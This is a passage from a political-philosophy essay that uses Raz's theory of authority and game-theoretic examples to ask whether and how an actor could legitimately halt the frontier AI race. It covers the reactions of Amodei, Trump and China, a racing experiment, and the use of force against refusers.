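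The political scientist David Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader can gain from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current position. Altman's support is more informative in one respect, because a company that thinks it is behind gives up a chance to catch up by agreeing to slow down. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. That is evidence of how far Amodei would go alone, but weaker evidence of what he would accept if his competitors had to do the same.

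The voluntary wait is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. This gap fits the view that companies will do more together than alone, but 14 days is very short. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Anthropic has offered to slow down to 85 when it needs to stop the car. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI would reach a critical level after six more generations of Anthropic's models. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of the legal length would total 360 to 540 days, which at least approaches the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals probably overstate the delay, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

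Outside evaluators could provide better evidence than the companies' own accounts. METR has already examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. That is a sensible precaution in a race, and METR was free to disclose that the removals mattered. Still, a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust METR's judgment without seeing much of what it was based on. Karpf doubts that such monitoring can do much without government penalties, which the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent can impose.

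The companies' words and actions make it fairly likely that some leading developers would prefer certain joint limits to an unrestricted race. They are much weaker evidence that these developers would prefer a complete stop, which Amodei explicitly rejects. On Raz's view, Amodei could be wrong about what Anthropic has reason to do, and Häggström and Lifland think the danger calls for much more than he proposes. But an actor that imposed a complete stop couldn't use Amodei's essays to show that Anthropic already accepted the case for it, and would have to show that he had misjudged the danger.

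## Developers and states that prefer to race

Amodei wants a slower race, but some governments have said they don't want to slow down at all. The day after Amodei published his September essay, President Trump said the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy to contain China, and European governments said that halting AI wasn't an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

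These reactions don't necessarily contradict the argument's first premise, that the racers have reason to stop together. The normal justification thesis concerns what people have reason to do, and people sometimes want things they have good reason to avoid. But it matters why each racer would rather race. If a race-ending actor could answer every objection by saying that the racers were mistaken about their own reasons, anyone could claim authority over anyone else in the same way.

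### The case for racing

The most common argument is that a rival will win otherwise. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepts that AI needs some safety measures, but he says that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also thinks staying ahead is important, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Someone can hold this view without thinking AI is safe. Trump said that winning would help deal with the risks, and he has a point, because a country two years ahead can spend a year on safety without losing its lead, and a country two weeks ahead can't. But this is mainly an argument against slowing down alone, because the United States would keep its lead if a halt stopped both countries at once.

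Another argument is that a halt would delay the benefits of AI. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China." The institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion, shortly after campaigners called for a ban in October 2025. China would gain no advantage if it stopped too, but people would still have to wait for the innovations. Suppose advanced AI would cure diseases that kill a million people a year, so that a one-year halt would lead to a million deaths. There are about 8 billion people, so the halt would still, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points.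 Anyone who takes the danger seriously will consider that a very small reduction, but someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will expect the halt to cause deaths and prevent none.

Some of the people making these arguments do doubt the danger. Trump said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", and his adviser David Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." They aren't obviously unreasonable, since about half or more of the researchers in the survey behind the two-state example's 15% risk gave less than a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

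Sacks also thinks the companies asking for rules would profit from them. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He argued that the plan imposes fixed costs, which a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). For example, a $10 million audit would take a thousandth of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but all the revenue of one with $10 million. Congress could exempt small models, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, especially ones people can download and modify.

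This charge is serious on Raz's theory, because his dependence thesis requires directives to rest on the subjects' own reasons. The legislator who made everyone drive on the right to enrich a relative violated that requirement. But a rule can make someone rich and still rest on good reasons, so showing that Anthropic would benefit isn't enough to prove the charge. Sacks's case would be strongest if the plan included costs that made sense only as a way to burden competitors. Some people who don't want to race also distrust Anthropic. Karpf, who favours regulation, points out that the company was boasting of a $30 trillion market while its chief executive called for restraint.

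In September Sacks had told the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But he opposed suspending competition law "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Competition law might forbid the agreement he recommends. Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do. The European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December. Liability can make a company careful about accidents it would survive, but it does much less about the worst ones, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue it after human extinction.

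### Four kinds of racer

The arguments for racing suit different racers, and so do the replies. Four kinds are worth separating:

- The reluctant racer races only because others do.
- The sceptic races because it underrates the danger.
- The gambler knows the danger but cares more about winning.
- The objector has good reason to reject the halt on offer, perhaps because it locks in a rival's lead.

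A real government can be several of these at once. Trump's remarks in September combined doubt about the danger, fear of China and a wish to win.

Philosophers disagree about whether people's reasons depend on what they care about. On one view, a person has reason to do something only if it serves some aim of hers. On another, some reasons apply to people whatever their aims, such as the reason not to endanger strangers. Raz's discussion of punishment fits the second view, since he describes people who have moral duties they deny. On both views, people can be wrong about their reasons because they are wrong about the facts. Someone who wants to live has reason not to drink from a poisoned well, even if she thinks the water is clean.

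| Racer | If all reasons depend on aims | If some reasons don't |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant racer | The argument works | The argument works |
| Sceptic | It works if the danger is real | It works if the danger is real |
| Gambler | It fails | It works, but the halt adds little to an existing duty |
| Objector | It fails if the halt serves its aims worse than racing would | It also depends on the danger to others and the fairness of the terms |

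### Racing because others do

A developer or state that races reluctantly does not undermine the argument, because it wants everyone to stop together. It is in the same position as the ten laboratories before anyone announces a halt. However, it can look exactly like a developer or state that prefers to race.

There is some experimental evidence that people race in response to one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a July 2026 study in which 338 participants, matched in pairs, ran imaginary companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points, whatever the rival did. A race lasted at least five rounds and averaged nine. The company that had gone further by the end won 100 points, which the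 two split if they tied.

The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Each participant's expected earnings in a nine-round race can be calculated from these rules.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe |
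|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, a pair would earn slightly more by racing. When it was 60% or 90%, they would earn far more if both held back. Even then, each participant had a strong incentive to race, because choosing Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe could win the whole prize. With a 90% maximum, that one choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback, so the participant could expect about 99 points.

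The experimenters had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. When the experimenters looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people copied their rivals. If the two companies were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds that the participant would now choose Unsafe were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

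The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both participants had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experimenters found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again before anyone relies on them.

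The rules also protected losing companies from setbacks, as Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Are More Diverse*, so a participant with no hope of catching up could choose Unsafe without risk. In a real AI race, a losing state would still suffer if the winner lost control of its AI. Pham and colleagues ran the same game with seven language models and found that models with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices could respond quite differently to their position in the race. Some could recite the rules but had trouble tracking where the game stood, so the models' choices are poor evidence of what people or governments would do.

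If racers copy one another, some of the apparent enthusiasm for racing would fade once a rival visibly stopped, which would help an actor trying to end the race. But participants who chose Unsafe in the first round, before they had anything to copy, also tended to choose it later, so at least some of them were probably not reluctant to race.

### The sceptic

A small change to the two-state example can make one state prefer a joint race to a joint pause. As before, the two states are equally capable and the loser of a safe race gets nothing. But one state now puts the risk from racing at 1% instead of 15%, and thinks a pause would reduce the value of the outcome by a tenth by delaying the benefits. It therefore expects 0.45 from a joint pause and 0.495 − 0.01*C* from a joint race, where winning safely is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If *C* is below 4.5, the state prefers the joint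 race and is in a deadlock. If *C* is between 4.5 and 54, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and if *C* is above 54, it is in a trust dilemma.

Deadlock is possible only if the state thinks that the risk is smaller than the share of the benefits it would lose by pausing.

| State's estimate of the risk | It prefers the joint race if *C* is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.5 |
| 1% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 0.5 |
| 10% or more | Never |

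A state that puts the risk at 1% should still want a joint pause if it thinks extinction would be at least five times as bad as victory would be good. This helps the race-ending actor, because such a state needs penalties or inspections to keep to a pause, but no one has to change its mind about the danger. Only a state that is extremely confident of its safety, or surprisingly unconcerned about extinction, prefers to race.

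If *C* is 4, the sceptic thinks the joint race is worth 0.455, just above the 0.45 it would get from a pause. But if the true risk is 15%, the race is worth −0.175. Pausing would then serve the sceptic's own aims far better than following its judgment would, so the argument works even if all reasons depend on aims.

The sceptic also loses much more by racing if it is wrong about the risk (0.625) than by halting if it is right (0.005). It should therefore prefer the halt if it sees even a 1% chance that the true risk is 15%, unless its own estimate already allows for that. For a sceptic with a *C* of 1, though, the chance has to be above about 17%.

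But it is unclear who decides that the sceptic is wrong. Experts disagree so widely about AI that the evidence may not support any single figure, and a state at the low end may have made no identifiable mistake. That state would be more like Finnis's farmer, who reasonably disagrees with his neighbours. Raz doesn't think that human error always counts in favour of authority. He says caution sometimes calls for submitting to authority and sometimes for rejecting it, because the people giving orders are fallible too. He adds that people have often done serious wrong by submitting out of a misguided sense of duty.

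To have authority over sceptics, an actor that ends the race must therefore judge the danger more reliably than they do, as well as be able to coordinate them. It could show that its judgement is more reliable by publishing its evidence, inviting hostile experts to examine it and making predictions that turn out to be right. Merely having more computing power than anyone else would not show this.

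### The gambler

Suppose a ruler accepts that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, but he cares only about dominating the world and considers a future without victory no better than extinction. Racing against an equal rival gives him a 42.5% chance of winning, while a permanent ban gives him none.

If all reasons depend on aims, the halt doesn't help this ruler follow any reason he has. So on Raz's test the actor has no authority over him, however much good the halt does for everyone else. The actor may still be justified in stopping him by force, but the ruler would have no duty to comply with its order.

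One way to resist this conclusion without changing one's view of reasons is to argue that the ruler's aims may not be the state's. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. If a state's reasons come from what its people care about, a government that gambles with their lives may be failing to act on the state's reasons. This argument would fail if the people were also willing to take the gamble, or if the actor were a company that its founder owned outright.

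If some reasons don't depend on a person's aims, the ruler has an excellent reason not to expose billions of people to a 15% risk of death, even if he doesn't care about them. The halt would help him follow that reason, which seems to give the actor some authority over him. But that authority might cover only details, such as how much computing power is too much, because the ruler should stop endangering people whether or not anybody announces a halt.

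### The objector

In the full model of Roussel and colleagues, the trailing state sometimes races while the leader pauses. In the earlier example, the leader had an 88% chance of winning if both paused, the loser of a safe race got nothing and *C* was 2. The trailing state therefore expects a payoff of 0.119 from a joint pause. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises from about 12% to 38%. Its expected payoff is then 0.208, even after allowing for a catastrophe, so a halt would leave it with little more than half of what it expects from racing.

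With these numbers, the equations in the paper's appendix imply that the leader pauses whatever its rival does once *C* is above 1.35, while the state behind won't join the pause until *C* reaches 3.56. Between those values, the leader is free to act responsibly partly because it expects to win anyway.

Better terms could bring the state behind into the halt. If the loser of a safe race could count on 0.1, the state behind would do about as well from a joint pause as from racing alone while the loser got nothing. But the promise would also benefit a state that cheated and lost, so removing the temptation to cheat would take about 0.35. Even if the winner handed over 0.35 of its prize, the leader would expect 0.61 from a joint pause, compared with 0.51 from pausing while its rival raced.

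China's reaction to Amodei's essay resembles this objection. Besides calling for restraint, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also warned that everyone, not just Americans, would be in serious danger if China took the lead. China's foreign ministry objected two days later, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). An editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times's *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

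The newspaper didn't reject all joint action. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that no winner could escape the risks of AI and that cooperation was the only way forward. In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Global Times reporters argued that the American companies wanted to protect their dominance, and noted that the companies were still adding computing power and preparing new models. A government that secretly wanted to win and one that would accept a fairer offer would both say much the same, so it's as hard to tell them apart as it was with the Soviet refusal in 1946.

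If the objection is sincere, the argument fails for this halt but could succeed for one with better terms. The actor would have to offer those terms, which would also help show whether the objection was sincere. A state that badly needs the benefits of AI might similarly accept a halt that exempted medical systems too limited to be dangerous.

The normal justification thesis compares following the halt with going on unaided, not with a fairer halt that the actor could have offered. If *C* rises to 5, the state behind gets only 0.038 by racing alone, so even a lopsided halt that gives it 0.119 leaves it better off. The uncomfortable consequence is that an actor could impose worse terms as the danger grows and still pass the test. In the extreme case, a state could demand nearly everything its rivals owned in return for saving their lives.

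Raz's defenders can appeal to the dependence thesis. The racers' reasons include a reason to share the burdens of a halt fairly, and an actor that ignores it to enrich itself isn't acting on its subjects' reasons. This seems right, but it means an actor has to show not only that everyone is better off than they would have been in the race, but also that its terms weren't needlessly unfair. Even if the actor can't show this, the objector may still have reason to stop. When *C* is 2 and the state behind races alone, it exposes the whole world, including many people who had no part in writing the unfair terms, to a risk of nearly 6%. On a view where reasons don't all depend on aims, the state should take that into account, but a duty to spare those people wouldn't require it to obey the leader.

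### How one refuser affects the others

One racer's refusal to stop can also weaken the actor's claim to authority over those that are willing. If one of the ten laboratories is certain to carry on, the disaster happens even if the other nine stop, and each of them would give up 1 for nothing. The actor's announcement then doesn't help the nine act on their reasons, so on Raz's test the actor has no authority over them either.

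Even if the tenth laboratory is a gambler with a clear moral duty to stop, the other nine have to decide based on what it will do, because its duty doesn't protect them if the laboratory ignores it. An actor could therefore prove that every racer ought to join the halt without having authority over any of them.

A rival's refusal to stop does much less damage if it isn't quite certain. Suppose eight of a laboratory's nine rivals are each 95% likely to stop. Stopping is still worthwhile for the laboratory if the ninth is more than about 7.5% likely to stop, because the disaster is so much worse than the loss from stopping. If that loss were 5 instead of 1, the ninth would have to be more than about 38% likely to stop.

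The example also assumes that a single racer makes the disaster certain. If instead each laboratory that carries on has a separate 10% chance of causing it, one refuser makes the halt less valuable but far from worthless. A laboratory gains 1 overall by stopping if the other nine all stop, and 0.8 if one of them refuses. It has reason to stop as long as no more than six of the others carry on.

Which version is closer to the truth depends on who refuses. If a leading developer will certainly build an uncontrollable system next year, everyone else's restraint is nearly pointless, but if the refuser is a small developer three years behind, the others have three years to make progress on safety or persuade it to stop. So the actor doesn't need every racer to comply before it can claim authority over the rest, but it probably needs the leaders to comply.

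### Forcing the refuser to stop

Perhaps the actor can use force against the refuser and have authority over everyone else. Raz's discussion of punishment gives this idea some support. Threats of punishment mainly affect people who would otherwise ignore their duties, but he says that by restraining these people the law also "reassures the morally conscientious", who no longer need to fear that the unscrupulous will take advantage of them.

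Force could do even more for the laboratories than for Raz's conscientious citizens, who would refrain from murder whether or not the police caught anyone. The nine laboratories have no reason to stop until somebody acts against the tenth. If each of the nine is 95% likely to stop and the actor has a 50% chance of stopping the tenth, the chance that all of a laboratory's rivals will stop rises from zero to about 33%. The expected gain from stopping is then 5.6.

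But Raz uses the example to show how much a government can do without authority. The nine laboratories would be just as reassured if the tenth had gone bankrupt, or if a hired security firm had cut off its electricity. The actor's claim to authority over the nine therefore has to rest on something they need from a directive, such as a common date, a limit on computing power or terms they can treat as settled, and not on force alone. If they do need something of this kind, the actor can have authority over the nine and mere power over the tenth, because Raz allows the same body to have authority over some people and only power over others.

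Whether the actor may use force depends on the reason for the refusal. On Raz's account, enforcers need no authority because they treat offenders in ways appropriate to people who have failed in their moral duties. The gambler fits this description best, since it knowingly endangers everyone for its own ambition. A sceptic may have done nothing blameworthy, but the actor could treat it like the disease carriers in Raz's quarantine example if the evidence of danger were strong. The case for using force on an objector is much weaker if the actor could have gained its agreement by offering better terms.

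Force is also harder to use on a state than on a laboratory. A government can cut off a company's electricity, but bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a war, which might be worse than the risk it removed. The actor might have to bribe such a state, or wait. Meanwhile, the actor's authority over other developers and states would depend on whether a halt was still worth joining without that state.

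The number of refusers also matters. If seven of the ten laboratories would keep racing unless somebody stopped them, the actor could still reassure the other three by disabling the seven. But the actor would then have forced most of the racers to stop, so it would be hard to say that it ended the race by helping them coordinate.

The nine would also have to believe that the actor would use force only on laboratories that broke the halt. If the actor was a leading developer itself, each of the nine might see an attack on the tenth as the actor's first step in removing its rivals. The actor could reduce this fear by publishing its rules in advance, letting outsiders decide when someone had broken them, and accepting the same penalties itself. How it treated an objector would be especially revealing, because using force on a laboratory with a fair complaint would show the other nine that their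 own complaints wouldn't count for much.
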